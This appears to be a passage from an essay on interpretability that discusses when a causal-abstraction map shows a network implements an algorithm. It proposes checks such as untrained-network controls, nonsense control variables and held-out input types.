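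Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, help explain what is odd about such translations. They assume each concept has its own block of units. An analyst can then recode the values within each block, or reorder the units while tracking which block each belongs to, without disturbing any match between blocks and concepts. Any other recoding breaks at least one possible match.

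For example, suppose we replace two bits, x₁ and x₂, with y₁, which is 1 if they differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. The setting used to be fixed but now depends on the state of another variable, much as in the second circuit. This gives a principled limit on recoding once the blocks are known. But in a network with distributed representations, finding the blocks is the hard part and usually takes a rotation that mixes the original units.

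### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the natural algorithm, and that with unrestricted maps, nearly every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They even find the theorem useful, because it shows how to control a network through the variables of whatever algorithm we choose.

Some argue that an implementation can be real without explaining much. Besides explaining recorded behaviour, we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. A mapping is explanatory if it helps us make these predictions, and it is more likely to help if it uses states that are natural to the way the system works.

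Suppose the two circuits both handle faces and now have to learn a version of the task in which the last pair are arrows. The three-gate circuit has to learn only how to compare arrows, since its final gate can stay as it is. In the second circuit, the component that computes the answer takes all four objects as input at once, so it would have to relearn how the arrows combine with the first pair. Someone who described the second circuit as having separate variables for the two pairs would expect it to learn faster than it does.

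Giving this reply means conceding much of the objection that the interpreter supplies the concept. If maps are unrestricted, saying that a network implements an algorithm tells us little more than that both solve the task. Playing the right causal role under some translation is also not enough to make a state a representation of the concept. Geiger and colleagues also expect the appropriate limits on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks, so they offer no general rule for choosing them.

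Interpreters are free to choose the map, but its predictions may still fail. Testing maps by their predictions is a better answer to Putnam than banning complicated maps, because it gives a reason to prefer some maps to others. It also means that whether a network has a concept depends partly on what we want to predict, so two researchers with different aims might reasonably give different answers about the same network.

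The sentiment experiment shows that a map has to be tested on demanding predictions. That map predicted the effects of swaps on new sentences, but it would have predicted the model's ordinary answers poorly, because those should depend on whether the description is favourable.

### Checks on a proposed mapping

A simple precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, as the eight-layer maps did with Pythia, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the variable. The original experiments with untrained networks of ordinary size showed that rotations pass this check more easily.

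Testing an untrained network may not reveal parasite features, however, because the directions that reliably change the output may appear only with training. To check for these features, researchers can fit the map to a variable that the trained model has no reason to use, such as a carry worth 7. This applies the idea behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions, as Arora and colleagues did in 2024. If the nonsense variable scores as well as the proposed one, the score mainly reflects the map's capacity.

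Researchers should also report accuracy for several levels of map complexity. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored about 100 per cent even before the model was trained, so a perfect score after training is weak evidence. A one-layer map succeeded only later in training, which makes its score stronger evidence. Together, the scores show that the model's states became easier to translate as it learned the task. They don't show how much complexity is too much, which the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues leaves open and which researchers never settled for probes either.

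The most useful test is to hold back whole kinds of input when fitting the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned something about the training names rather than a general way to find the giver. For the carry, an analyst could fit the map to two-digit sums and test it on three-digit ones, or on numbers written as words. They could also predict which sums should fail if they delete the proposed variable, since deleting a real carry should mostly affect sums that need one.

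A map that fails on a new kind of input may still have found a representation that holds for some inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two faces have the same expression but can't do the same with arrows. Geiger and colleagues would say that her internal state represents sameness within a limited domain at best. Likewise, a network variable that works for faces but fails for arrows may still deserve the label "same expression".
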